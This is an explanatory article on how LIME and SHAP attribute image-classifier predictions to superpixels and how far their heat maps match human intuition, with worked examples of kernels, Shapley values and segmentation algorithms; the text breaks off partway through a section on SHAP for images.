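# Do LIME and SHAP explanations of image classifiers agree with human intuition?

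## What LIME and SHAP do, and what agreement with intuition means

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) each explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, both methods hide parts of a photograph, record how the classifier's output changes, and score each part's contribution to the prediction. The scores usually appear as a heat map over the photograph, which a person uses to judge whether the classifier relied on relevant parts of the photograph.

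These maps agree with human intuition only partly. How much they agree depends on how the software divides the image into parts, what it puts in place of a hidden part, and how researchers score the agreement. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a classifier can reach the right label in a way no person would, and an accurate explanation then looks wrong to people.

An image classifier takes in pixels and returns a score, often a probability, for each of its classes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, where they gave Google's Inception network a photograph and it returned scores of 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. The network doesn't give reasons for these scores, so LIME produces a separate explanation for each one. The guitar was acoustic, and the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted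 the fretboard, which makes the mistake easier to understand.

Both methods produce post-hoc local explanations. A post-hoc explanation is made after training and leaves the model unchanged, whereas a small decision tree is readable from the start. A local explanation covers one prediction (this photograph, this patient), not the classifier's behaviour across a whole dataset. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, also classes both methods as model-agnostic because they need only inputs and outputs, so they can explain a neural network or a random forest. An attribution is the number that an explanation gives to one part of the input. It is positive if that part raised the score for the class and negative if it lowered the score.

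### The common procedure

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a grey cat asleep on a red sofa a score of 0.90 for "cat". In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) describe the steps shared by methods such as LIME and SHAP: segment the image, draw samples, perturb, predict, and attribute.

The software first cuts the photograph into regions, say 50 of them, and then hides or shows each region as a whole. It uses regions rather than single pixels because the information in an image lies mostly in the relationships among many pixels, and blanking one pixel hardly changes the score. A common kind of region is the superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. One ear of the cat might be a region, the flank two or three more, and the arm of the sofa another. The basic procedure cannot distinguish anything smaller than a region,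 so if the ear and a strip of upholstery fall into the same one, they get the same attribution.

Next the software generates lists of 50 ones and zeros, where a one keeps a region and a zero hides it. Each list describes one perturbed sample, a copy of the photograph with some regions hidden. There are 2 to the power of 50 possible lists, about a quadrillion, so the software uses only a few hundred or a few thousand. It can choose each one or zero at random, with equal odds, or it can start with the lists that hide almost nothing or almost everything. The standard software for Kernel SHAP, the form of SHAP closest to LIME, takes roughly the second approach.

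The software then hides regions by filling them with a replacement value, such as plain grey or a mean colour, because this kind of classifier needs a full grid of pixels. The classifier therefore responds to the replacement as well as to the absence of the original pixels.

The classifier scores every perturbed sample. The score for "cat" might fall from 0.90 to 0.87 when the sofa arm and tail are greyed out, and to 0.35 when the face is. The method records each sample's list of ones and zeros with its score, and uses no other information about the classifier. These queries can take up most of the running time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining each prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes.

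The software computes one attribution per region from the collected pairs. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a surrogate model, a simple formula that approximates the classifier's score by adding up one weight for every visible region. These weights are the attributions. The two methods differ in how heavily each perturbed sample counts in the fit. For the cat, the result might be +0.41 for the face, +0.12 for an ear, +0.02 for the sofa arm and −0.03 for a window behind it.

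Last, the software draws the picture. A heat map colours every region by its attribution, while LIME's pictures often show only the few most influential regions, sometimes in green if they raised the score and red if they lowered it. Someone has to decide how many regions to show, and a picture of the top three can look far more sensible than one of the top ten.

Tabular data doesn't need to be divided into regions, because the columns take their place. The software keeps some columns of a record and replaces the others with a reference value or with values drawn from a suitable distribution. For example, an explanation of one *Titanic* passenger's predicted chance of survival is a short list with sex and age at the top. How both methods work is often easier to follow on tables, because readers already know what those columns mean, while a patch of similar pixels may not mean anything to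 them.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sorted 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, by how they remove features, which model output they track, and how they summarize each feature's influence. They connect all these methods to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which removes one circumstance and checks whether the effect disappears. People often reason about causes this way, though few would test several thousand random deletions from one photograph, as these methods can.

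LIME can attribute a prediction only to patches of the image that it can hide. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label.

LIME and Kernel SHAP can share every step up to the fit, so Pihlgren and Främling use the two names only for the calculation of the attributions. But published comparisons often run each method as released, so a difference between "LIME" and "SHAP" may come from the regions or the replacement value rather than from that calculation.

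### Where the two methods came from

Both methods came out of the University of Washington, a year apart. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, were concerned with trust, and their opening example is a doctor who receives a prediction of flu. If the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, the doctor can compare that with medical knowledge and decide whether to act on the prediction. They promised to explain the predictions of any classifier "in an interpretable and faithful manner". They wrote that only a complete description of the model could be completely faithful, so LIME aims to match the classifier's behaviour only near the input being explained.

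In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a sum with one term per feature. They connected these methods to the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It divides a group's winnings among its players by averaging what each player adds over all the orders in which the players could join. If the players are image regions and the winnings are the classifier's score, the same rule gives each region an attribution. Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution that meets three conditions they considered desirable, one of which is that the attributions add up to the classifier's output. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, so SHAP is a family of approximations. Kernel SHAP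 follows the procedure above and works on any model, while Deep SHAP is faster but needs access to the layers of a neural network.

The SHAP paper also promised "better consistency with human intuition", but it used intuition differently from the LIME paper. In the LIME paper, intuition is a check on the classifier, so a doctor who sees a strange explanation should distrust the prediction. Lundberg and Lee used intuition to check the explanation method. Their test assumes that a good explanation agrees with the one given by people who understand the model, and they ran it on toy problems simple enough for the participants to know the rule. Nobody understands a deep image network that well. When a heat map of such a network looks odd, someone following the LIME paper would blame the network, while someone following Lundberg and Lee would blame the map. The map alone is not enough to tell who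 is right.

Both methods nevertheless spread widely. Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing the LIME paper by January 2025, and *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) calls SHAP and LIME the two most popular explanation methods.

### Agreement with what?

A claim that an explanation "agrees" may mean that it matches people, that it matches the classifier, or that it matches another explanation.

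Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people consider good reasons. Researchers can measure it by asking people to rate explanations or choose between them. They can also compare the explanation with a human reference mask, the part of the image that people marked as important for recognising the class. A common score for that comparison is intersection over union (IoU, also called the Jaccard coefficient), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If people mark 10,000 pixels of a cat, the explanation's top regions cover 8,000, and 6,000 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 6,000 divided by 12,000, or 0.5.

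Stefanowski's *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of the papers said that explanations serve users, but most of them had run no user study.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the classifier used. Suppose nearly every cat in the training photographs lay on a sofa, and the classifier learned to respond to sofas. A faithful explanation of the cat photograph would then colour the sofa. Most people would find that absurd and prefer an explanation that coloured the whiskers, even though it would be false. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, make the same point with grass as a cue for cows, and conclude that no comparison with regions marked by people can establish what caused a classifier's decision.

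Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is harmful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. This may be the worst case, they write, because the judge believes the explanation shows the model's reasoning. They list the SHAP paper among the works that confuse the two properties.

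Jacovi and Goldberg's rule for research is that people should have no part in judging faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model works would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people do better work with explanations than without doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though every explanation would be nonsense. The rule fits image networks well, but it seems too strict for Lundberg and Lee's toy problems, where the participants knew how the output was produced. Even there, people who know exactly how an output was produced may disagree about how to divide the credit for it.

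Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests of faithfulness that involve no people. The deletion test hides parts of the image from highest attribution to lowest and tracks the class score; the faster the score falls, the better the explanation. The insertion test starts from a fully hidden or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order, so a faster rise is better. Researchers usually report each result as the area under the curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* that these tests check whether the highlighted regions drive the output, not whether they mean anything to a human reader.

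Deletion and insertion still measure faithfulness only indirectly. Like LIME and SHAP, they hide regions of the image, so their results also depend on the replacement value. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, considers tests of this type severely limited as measures of faithfulness. Nobody can observe the classifier's decision process directly, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, in which different indirect measures can lead to different conclusions.

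IoU can also measure whether LIME and SHAP agree with each other, with a second explanation in place of the human reference mask. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) uses it on images of blood smears to compare LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, a method that uses the inner layers of a network. Because this comparison involves no human mask, a high IoU does not show that the maps are plausible. It does not show that they are faithful either, since LIME and SHAP may use the same regions and the same grey filling and so make the same mistake. The malaria study considers whether agreement among the three maps could be a sign that a particular prediction is correct, and it recommends tests on independent data before anyone relies on it.

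## How LIME and SHAP turn perturbed samples into scores

LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit their surrogate model to a table. Each row holds one perturbed sample's list of ones and zeros and the classifier's output for that sample. The weights each method gives the rows can alone change an attribution from positive to negative.

A toy example shows this more clearly than a photograph, because its table has only four rows. Lundberg and Lee invented a sickness score for a patient who may have a fever, a cough, both or neither. The score is 5 with exactly one symptom, 2 with both and 0 with neither. This is medically odd, since a second symptom lowers the score, but it makes the effect of each symptom depend on the other. LIME and SHAP differ in how they handle such interactions. The patient to be explained has both symptoms, so the task is to work out how much of the score of 2 comes from the fever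 and how much from the cough.

### LIME's weighted regression

Let z stand for one row of ones and zeros, and f(z) for the classifier's output on the perturbed sample that the row describes. The surrogate model is

g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

with one term for every region. The coefficients b₁, b₂ and so on are the attributions. The intercept b₀ is the surrogate's estimate for an input with everything hidden. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the coefficients that make the following sum over all samples as small as possible:

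Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The squared part is the surrogate's error on one sample. The factor π(z) is the weight of that sample, and it comes from a proximity kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between the perturbed sample and the original, and σ is the width of the kernel. A sample with nothing hidden has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as more of the image is hidden. When σ is small, only samples that closely resemble the original affect the fit, whereas a very large σ makes all samples count about equally.

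Ribeiro and colleagues also penalize complexity, which limits the explanation to K regions. Their algorithm first picks the K regions with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fits those regions' weights by ordinary least squares. They set K to 10 for the photograph with the guitar.

The released software works a little differently. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe its default settings for images. It draws 1,000 samples and gives every region an even chance of being visible in each. It keeps all regions in the fit and uses ridge regression, which shrinks every coefficient slightly, though with this many samples the shrinkage hardly matters. It measures distance by the cosine distance between a sample's list and a list of all ones. As a result, the weight depends only on the share t of regions that are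 missing:

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 × 0.25²))

A sample with a tenth of its regions missing has a weight of 0.98, and one with half of them missing has a weight of 0.50. But because each region has even odds of being removed, the software almost never draws a sample with only a tenth missing. With 50 regions, about 19 samples out of 20 have between 18 and 32 regions missing, so their weights lie between 0.73 and 0.28. LIME's fit is therefore "local" only in a loose sense, since it depends almost entirely on copies that lack a third or more of the photograph. GLIME, a later variant, draws its samples closer to the original.

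### The Shapley formula, and a kernel that reproduces it

The Shapley value averages what a feature adds over all the orders in which the features could join. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present, and M for the total number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

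The two symptoms can come in only two orders. If the fever comes first, it raises the sickness score from 0 to 5, and the cough then lowers it to 2. If the cough comes first, it raises the score to 5, and the fever then lowers it to 2. Each symptom contributes +5 in one order and −3 in the other, so its attribution is the average, (5 − 3)/2 = 1. The two attributions add up to the patient's score of 2.

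For a photograph with 50 regions, the exact sum is far too long to compute. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's own regression can produce Shapley values, provided that it has no complexity penalty and replaces the proximity kernel with what they call the Shapley kernel:

π(z) = (M − 1) / ( C(M, k) × k × (M − k) )

Here k is the number of visible regions in the row, and C(M, k) is the number of rows with exactly k visible regions. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, because the formula then divides by zero. The surrogate must therefore match the classifier exactly on the fully hidden input and on the original, so the software can treat these as two fixed conditions and fit the other rows by ordinary weighted regression.

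For the sickness score, the conditions fix b₀ at 0 and make the two attributions add up to 2. The two remaining rows, fever alone and cough alone, both have an output of 5 and equal weight, so the best fit again gives each symptom 1 point.

The Shapley kernel gives the most weight to rows that show almost none or almost all of the regions. With 50 regions, the 50 rows that show a single region have a combined weight of 1, and so do the 50 rows that hide a single region. The 126 trillion rows that show exactly half of the regions have a combined weight of 0.08. A nearly blank image therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME's proximity kernel gives a nearly blank image almost no weight. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, one with 10 inputs and one that used 3 of its 100 inputs, Kernel SHAP reached accurate Shapley values with fewer queries than earlier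 sampling methods needed. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

### The sickness score under LIME

LIME's answer for the same patient depends on the width of the kernel. Suppose that LIME uses all four rows and no penalty, and that every missing symptom multiplies a row's weight by q, a number between 0 and 1. The row with both symptoms then has weight 1, each row with one symptom has weight q, and the row with neither has weight q². A narrow kernel corresponds to a small q. The two symptoms play identical roles, so they share one coefficient b, and the quantity to minimise is

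(2 − b₀ − 2b)² + 2q(5 − b₀ − b)² + q²(0 − b₀)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to b₀ and b to zero gives two equations, whose solution is

b₀ = 8 / (1 + q)² and b = (5q − 3) / (1 + q)

The formula for b is a weighted average of fever's two effects on the score. Fever changes the score by +5 when there is no cough and by −3 when there is one, and LIME gives these effects weights of q and 1. At q = 1, both effects count equally and each symptom gets +1, its Shapley value. At q = 0.6, the weighted effects cancel and each symptom gets 0. As q approaches 0, each symptom's attribution approaches −3.

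| Symptoms present | True score | LIME's weight | LIME's surrogate, q = 1 | LIME's surrogate, q = 0.6 | LIME's surrogate, q near 0 | Kernel SHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only one | 5 | q | 3 | 3.1 | 5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | q² | 2 | 3.1 | 8 | 0 |
| *Attribution of each symptom* | | | *+1* | *0* | *−3* | *+1* |

No additive formula can fit all the true scores. If one symptom adds 5 points, two should add 10, but the patient with both scores only 2. Every surrogate in the table therefore gets at least one score wrong, and the weights determine which. With q near 0, LIME matches the scores of the patient and both near neighbours but predicts 8 for a healthy person. Kernel SHAP is exact for the patient and the healthy person but badly wrong for anyone with a single symptom.

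The −3 is correct, although it looks like a mistake because a fever ought to count towards a sickness score. It measures the fever's effect on this patient's score, which would rise from 2 to 5 if the fever were cured. The Shapley value of +1 is the fever's share when the 2 points are divided between the symptoms. A doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that curing the fever would lower the score by a point. The −3 can't serve as the fever's share, because two such shares add up to −6 instead of 2.

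*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) shows that the same misreading is possible with only one input. Its example model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, so the Shapley value of x for that person is +2. Any change to x would lower the score, but the positive Shapley value could naturally be misread to mean that a larger x would raise it.

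LIME's default settings for images would put the sickness example close to the narrow end. If the two symptoms were two image regions, the default kernel would give a weight of 0.50 to a row with one region missing and 0.0003 to the row with both missing. Without a penalty, each region would get about −2.99. (With 50 regions the situation is different, because hardly any samples are close to the original.)

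The choice of kernel does not affect the scores when the features do not interact. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee derive a SHAP attribution equal to a feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between its actual value and its average. Garreau and Mardaoui derive the same expression for image LIME, except that it is summed over the pixels of a region and uses the replacement value instead of the average. This expression does not depend on the kernel's width. So if both methods use the same regions and the same replacement value, any difference between their attributions comes from interactions between regions, sampling noise, or penalties.

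### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Lundberg and Lee argued that Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy three properties an attribution should have.

*Local accuracy* requires the intercept and the attributions to add up exactly to the classifier's output for the original input. LIME at q = 1 gives each symptom the "right" attribution of 1 but fails this test because its intercept is 2, which makes the total 4.

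*Missingness* requires that a feature absent from the original input get an attribution of zero. This barely constrains image explanations, since every region is present in the original photograph. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), a later paper from the same group, uses the word for a stronger condition, under which any feature that never changes the output gets zero.

*Consistency* requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its attribution must not be lower in the second. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show that the Saabas method, which credits features in the order the tree splits on them, breaks this rule. They start from a decision tree that predicts a high risk only for patients with both fever and cough, then alter it so that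 a cough adds some extra risk by itself. In the altered tree, the Saabas method gives cough a smaller attribution than fever, although cough now matters more.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem that only the Shapley value has all three properties rests on a 1985 proof by the economist H. Peyton Young. That proof used one more condition, which Lundberg and Lee considered redundant here, but some symmetry condition seems to be necessary. For example, the rule "always add the fever first" gives the fever +5 and the cough −3, which add up to 2. The rule is also consistent, since a symptom that contributes more in every situation also contributes more in this one. Only a requirement to treat interchangeable features alike excludes it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) includes such a requirement, called restricted symmetry, alongside versions of the other three properties,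 and proves uniqueness from all four.

There can be good reasons to give up symmetry. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If one feature completely determines another, the cause then gets all the credit. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes a wider family, the probabilistic values, which also average a feature's contributions but may use other weights. LIME's (5q − 3)/(1 + q) belongs to that family for every q. A set of axioms distinguishes the Shapley value from the rest of the family, but no proof can show whether a heat map needs to satisfy them.

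Kumar and colleagues list three axioms behind the classical version of Shapley values. These are symmetry, a dummy axiom (a player who never contributes gets nothing) and additivity, which requires the attributions for the sum of two games to equal the sum of the attributions for each game. They quote a game theory textbook in which Osborne and Rubinstein call additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other two. Additivity makes sense for a model that adds up separate effects. But for a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero, Shapley values give every feature an equal share of the output, even if one feature has a far larger value than the rest. That division is fair, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what sets this input apart.

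The theorem also applies to only one fixed way of turning a row of ones and zeros into an input. Changing the replacement value changes the game and therefore the Shapley values. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) examined several versions of Shapley values in use and found that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". Some versions even assign credit to features the model does not use.

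The user also has to choose whether to explain the classifier's probability, its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chances for and against) or its yes-or-no answer. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared these outputs for the same simple statistical model. Changing the output could change which feature had the most important Shapley value, and even whether a feature counted for or against the outcome.

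The choice of players also matters, and it is the choice most like cutting an image into regions. Suppose the patient's file records the fever twice, as a ticked box and as a thermometer reading, and the score counts a fever if either entry is present. Every patient's score stays the same, but there are now three players, so the cough comes first in only a third of the orders. It contributes +5 in those and −3 in the others, so its Shapley value is 5/3 − 2 = −1/3, down from +1 when the fever was recorded once. Each fever entry gets 7/6. Kumar and colleagues prove the general form of this result and point out that, in an audit for discrimination, the apparent influence of a sensitive feature could depend on whether the auditor also counted a feature that duplicates it.

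*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a more radical objection by proving that an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. It counts a feature as relevant if the feature appears in at least one rule that explains the prediction and has no condition that can be dropped. The proof shows that functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs can have this problem, whatever the number of variables. It doesn't show how common the problem is, and large image networks are very different from these functions. Still, a Shapley value can satisfy every axiom and point to a feature that a person reasoning with rules would dismiss.

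### What LIME's scores approach on images

LIME has no comparable theorem behind its choice of weights, and nobody had worked out what its attributions for images converge to until 2021. Garreau and Mardaoui then proved that, as the number of samples grows, the attributions approach fixed values that depend on the classifier, the image and its regions, and LIME's settings. Their guarantee is much too loose for practical use, because the number of samples it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of regions and includes a factor of about 6 × 10^27 at the default kernel width. In experiments on handwritten digits, however, 1,000 samples were enough to come close to the predicted values.

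The general expression for the limit is long, but with a very wide kernel it becomes simple:

attribution of region j = 2 × (average output with j visible − average output over all samples)

We can check the value at q = 1 using the sickness score. The average score with a fever is (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, and the average over all four rows is 3. Twice the difference is 1, which matches.

Garreau and Mardaoui then applied their result to a shape detector, a classifier simple enough for anyone to know what a good explanation would be. It returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, LIME gives that superpixel a score of 1 and all others 0, as one would hope. If the shape extends over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about 1/2 to the power of p − 1, so two superpixels get about 1/2 each, three get 1/4 and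 four get 1/8. The scores shrink because showing one piece of the shape changes the output only if all the other pieces are visible too.

They consider this sensible because the score goes to the relevant superpixels and is the same for each. The Shapley value would also treat them alike, but it would give each of them 1/p, so that the shares always add up to 1. LIME's score shrinks much faster as the shape covers more superpixels. With ten, the Shapley value of each is 0.1 and LIME's score is about 0.002. So small a score would also be hard to measure, because only about one in 1,024 random samples shows all ten superpixels, and LIME uses 1,000 samples by default. The size of the piece in each superpixel makes no difference, so if the tip of the shape barely crosses into a second superpixel, the score of the first is still cut in half.

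For real networks, Garreau and Mardaoui found a connection between LIME and integrated gradients, another explanation method. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a replacement image to the original, measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel at each step, averages these sensitivities for each pixel, and multiplies each average by the pixel's total change. If the network is smooth enough, LIME's score for a superpixel should be close to the sum of the integrated gradients inside it. They tested this by comparing the top five superpixels under both methods on 1,000 images per network, using the Jaccard index, which here is the IoU of the two lists of superpixels.

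On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, the index was 0.99 for a network with a single hidden layer, which was right only 35% of the time, and 0.71 for a network of 12 layers. On larger photographs from the ImageNet challenge, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, all convolutional networks from the 2010s. An index of 0.35 means that the lists share roughly two or three of their five superpixels, while a random choice would give an index of about 0.05. The link therefore exists but weakens as networks become more complex, and the scores were often quite different even where the lists overlapped. The link is absent in models such as random forests, whose output changes in jumps and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

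### The test against human intuition

Lundberg and Lee also asked 30 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to divide credit for the sickness score of 2 among the symptoms. Another 52 people heard a story about three men whose joint earnings depended on the highest score any of them achieved on a set of questions. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so together they earned $5, which the participants divided among them. In both cases Lundberg and Lee took the most common answer as the human explanation. They found that it agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an explanation method for neural networks.

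In the profit story, the man with 5 correct answers adds $5 if he arrives before the man with 4, and $1 if he arrives after him. Each happens in half of the orders, so his Shapley share is $3. The man with 4 adds $4 if he arrives before the man with 5 and nothing otherwise, so his share is $2. The man with no correct answers never adds anything, so his share is $0. A narrow LIME kernel instead measures what the group would lose without each man. Without the top scorer they would earn $4 instead of $5, and without either of the others they would still earn $5, so the attributions approach 1, 0 and 0.

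Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Boxes with a SMILE*, repeated the sickness comparison to test SMILE, their variant of LIME. SMILE keeps LIME's linear regression but draws a group of further samples around each sample and bases the weights on the statistical distance between groups. Their version includes a third symptom, congestion, which does not affect the score. SHAP and SMILE both gave positive values to fever and cough and zero to congestion, in line with the human answer, while LIME gave negative values to all three.

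LIME's negative values for fever and cough match the formula, which gives negative values for any q below 0.6. The small negative value for congestion is harder to justify. With all the rows included, the weights used above and no penalty, a symptom that never affects the score gets exactly zero, so this value may come from random sampling or a different kernel. Aslansefat and colleagues report no new participants and describe their figure as adapted from the 2017 paper, so their re-run adds evidence about the software but not about people.

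The original study's evidence for "consistency with human intuition" may not apply to explanations of images. Its participants knew the rule, had only two or three named factors to weigh, and did not look at any images. Someone judging a heat map of a photograph faces dozens of unnamed patches and may not be able to tell what each one contributes.

The sickness score is also a weak test of Shapley values in particular. Fever and cough are interchangeable in the rule, so anyone who splits the 2 points equally gets the Shapley answer. The two follow-up studies have the same weakness. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people a small decision tree in which fever and cough together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what SHAP gives. A smaller group gave more to fever, which the tree tests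 first, and an even smaller group gave more to cough.

The study in *Explainable AI for Trees* used 33 people, four rules and three patients for each rule, and the Shapley-based methods matched the most popular answer in all 12 cases. But splitting the score equally among the symptoms that count would also have matched that answer every time. The rules treated fever and cough alike, and four patients had neither symptom, four had only a cough, and four had both. All 12 had a headache, which no rule used.

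The profit story is therefore the most informative test, because the men are not interchangeable and several answers seem reasonable. One could give the whole $5 to the top scorer, or divide it in proportion to the scores, which would give him about $2.78 and the runner-up $2.22. The most common answer still favoured SHAP, which is evidence that many people share credit roughly as Shapley did. However, this is only one story, and the most common answer among the 52 responses may not have come from a majority.

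The wording of the task also matters. Lundberg and Lee asked people to assign credit, which is the problem the Shapley value solves. If they had asked which symptom to treat in order to lower the score, the right answer would have been neither alone, and LIME's −3 would have seemed the intuitive answer. People also don't usually divide up credit when they explain something. In a review of social-science research cited by Kumar and colleagues, the computer scientist Tim Miller reports that people explain why one thing happened rather than another, and choose only a few causes. One of his examples is a beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to name the temperature, because the long wings could not have appeared without it, whereas either mutation could have replaced the other. An additive explanation has to divide the outcome among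 the temperature and both mutations.

Lundberg and Lee tested the methods on images, but without human judges. They took a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and removed the pixels that each method chose as best for turning an 8 into a 3, up to 20% of the image. They then measured how far the network's log-odds moved from one digit to the other over 20 random images. The methods that came closer to Shapley values did better. This test is similar to the deletion test in that it measures faithfulness, so it doesn't show whether people would find the maps intuitive.

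Agreement with people became less regular when a trained classifier replaced the known rule. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) collected the contributions that people assigned to the features of individual cases and correlated them with SHAP values, giving extra weight to the top and bottom of each ranking. The average agreement differed from case to case. In most cases, the classifier was right and the paper described the agreement as strong, but its threshold for "strong" was a correlation of only 0.20.

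## How the image is cut into regions

Unlike the sickness example, with its two named symptoms, a photograph has no named parts, so a segmentation algorithm has to divide it into regions before LIME or SHAP can assign credit to them. How the image is divided limits what the explanation can show.

The way an image is divided into regions determines how many numbers LIME has to estimate. With 16 regions, it estimates 16 attributions and an intercept. With 300 regions, it has to estimate 301 numbers, usually from the same 1,000 samples, so each estimate is noisier. The division also determines which shapes an explanation can highlight, because each region gets only one attribution, and how much of the image disappears when a region is hidden. Greying out a region that holds a whole cat removes the cat, but if the cat is split into forty fragments, greying out one of them leaves most of it visible,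 and the score for "cat" may barely change. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that a different segmentation amounts to a different explanation problem. Pihlgren and Främling found that segmentation and smoothing affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did.

### Four superpixel algorithms

Most software uses superpixels. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes superpixels as closer to human perception than pixels are. This is true in the limited sense that their borders tend to follow visible edges. But the algorithms use only colour, brightness and position, so a white paw on a white cushion can easily end up in the same region as the cushion.

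*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four of these algorithms, including LIME's default, Quickshift. Quickshift treats every pixel as a point in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions for colour and two for position. It estimates how crowded the neighbourhood around each point is, then links each pixel to a nearby one in a more crowded spot, if there is one within a set maximum distance. These links lead to local peaks in crowding, and all the pixels that lead to the same peak form one superpixel. The user can change the width of the neighbourhood and the maximum length of a link, but cannot directly choose the number or size of the regions.

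SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) does let the user ask for a number of regions, k. It works as follows:

1. It places k centres on a regular grid. For an image of N pixels, the spacing is S = √(N/k), so 50 regions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels start about 32 pixels apart.
2. It moves each centre to the spot with the weakest edge in the surrounding 3 by 3 pixels, so that no centre starts on a border.
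3. It assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, searching only a window of 2S by 2S pixels around each centre.
4. It moves every centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats the assignment until the centres hardly move.
5. It attaches stray pixels to a neighbouring region.

"Nearest" in the third step combines the difference in colour, d_c, with the distance in the image, d_s:

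D = √( d_c² + (d_s/S)² × m² )

The user sets m. With m = 10, a colour difference of 10 units counts as much as a distance of one full grid spacing from the centre. A large m therefore gives compact, almost square regions, and a small m gives ragged ones that follow colour.

The Felzenszwalb algorithm builds regions by merging pixels. Each pixel starts as its own segment, and the algorithm goes through pairs of neighbouring pixels from most to least alike. If the two pixels are in different segments, it merges those segments when the difference between them is small compared with the differences already inside them. This can produce one huge region for a clear sky and dozens of tiny ones for a patch of gravel, and the user has little direct control over either.

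Compact Watershed treats the image as a landscape, with strong edges as ridges and uniform areas as valleys. Water rises from starting points, called markers, and reaches the pixels with the weakest edges first. Borders form where the floods from two markers meet. The "compact" version also penalizes distance from the marker, which keeps the regions similar in size.

### What SHAP uses for images

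"SHAP for images" can refer to several procedures. Kernel SHAP can run on the same superpixels as LIME. The SHAP software package also has a Gradient Explainer, which gives each pixel an attribution but needs access to the network's gradients. Its Partition Explainer needs only the classifier's outputs and works on a hierarchy of rectangles. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Partition Explainer works.

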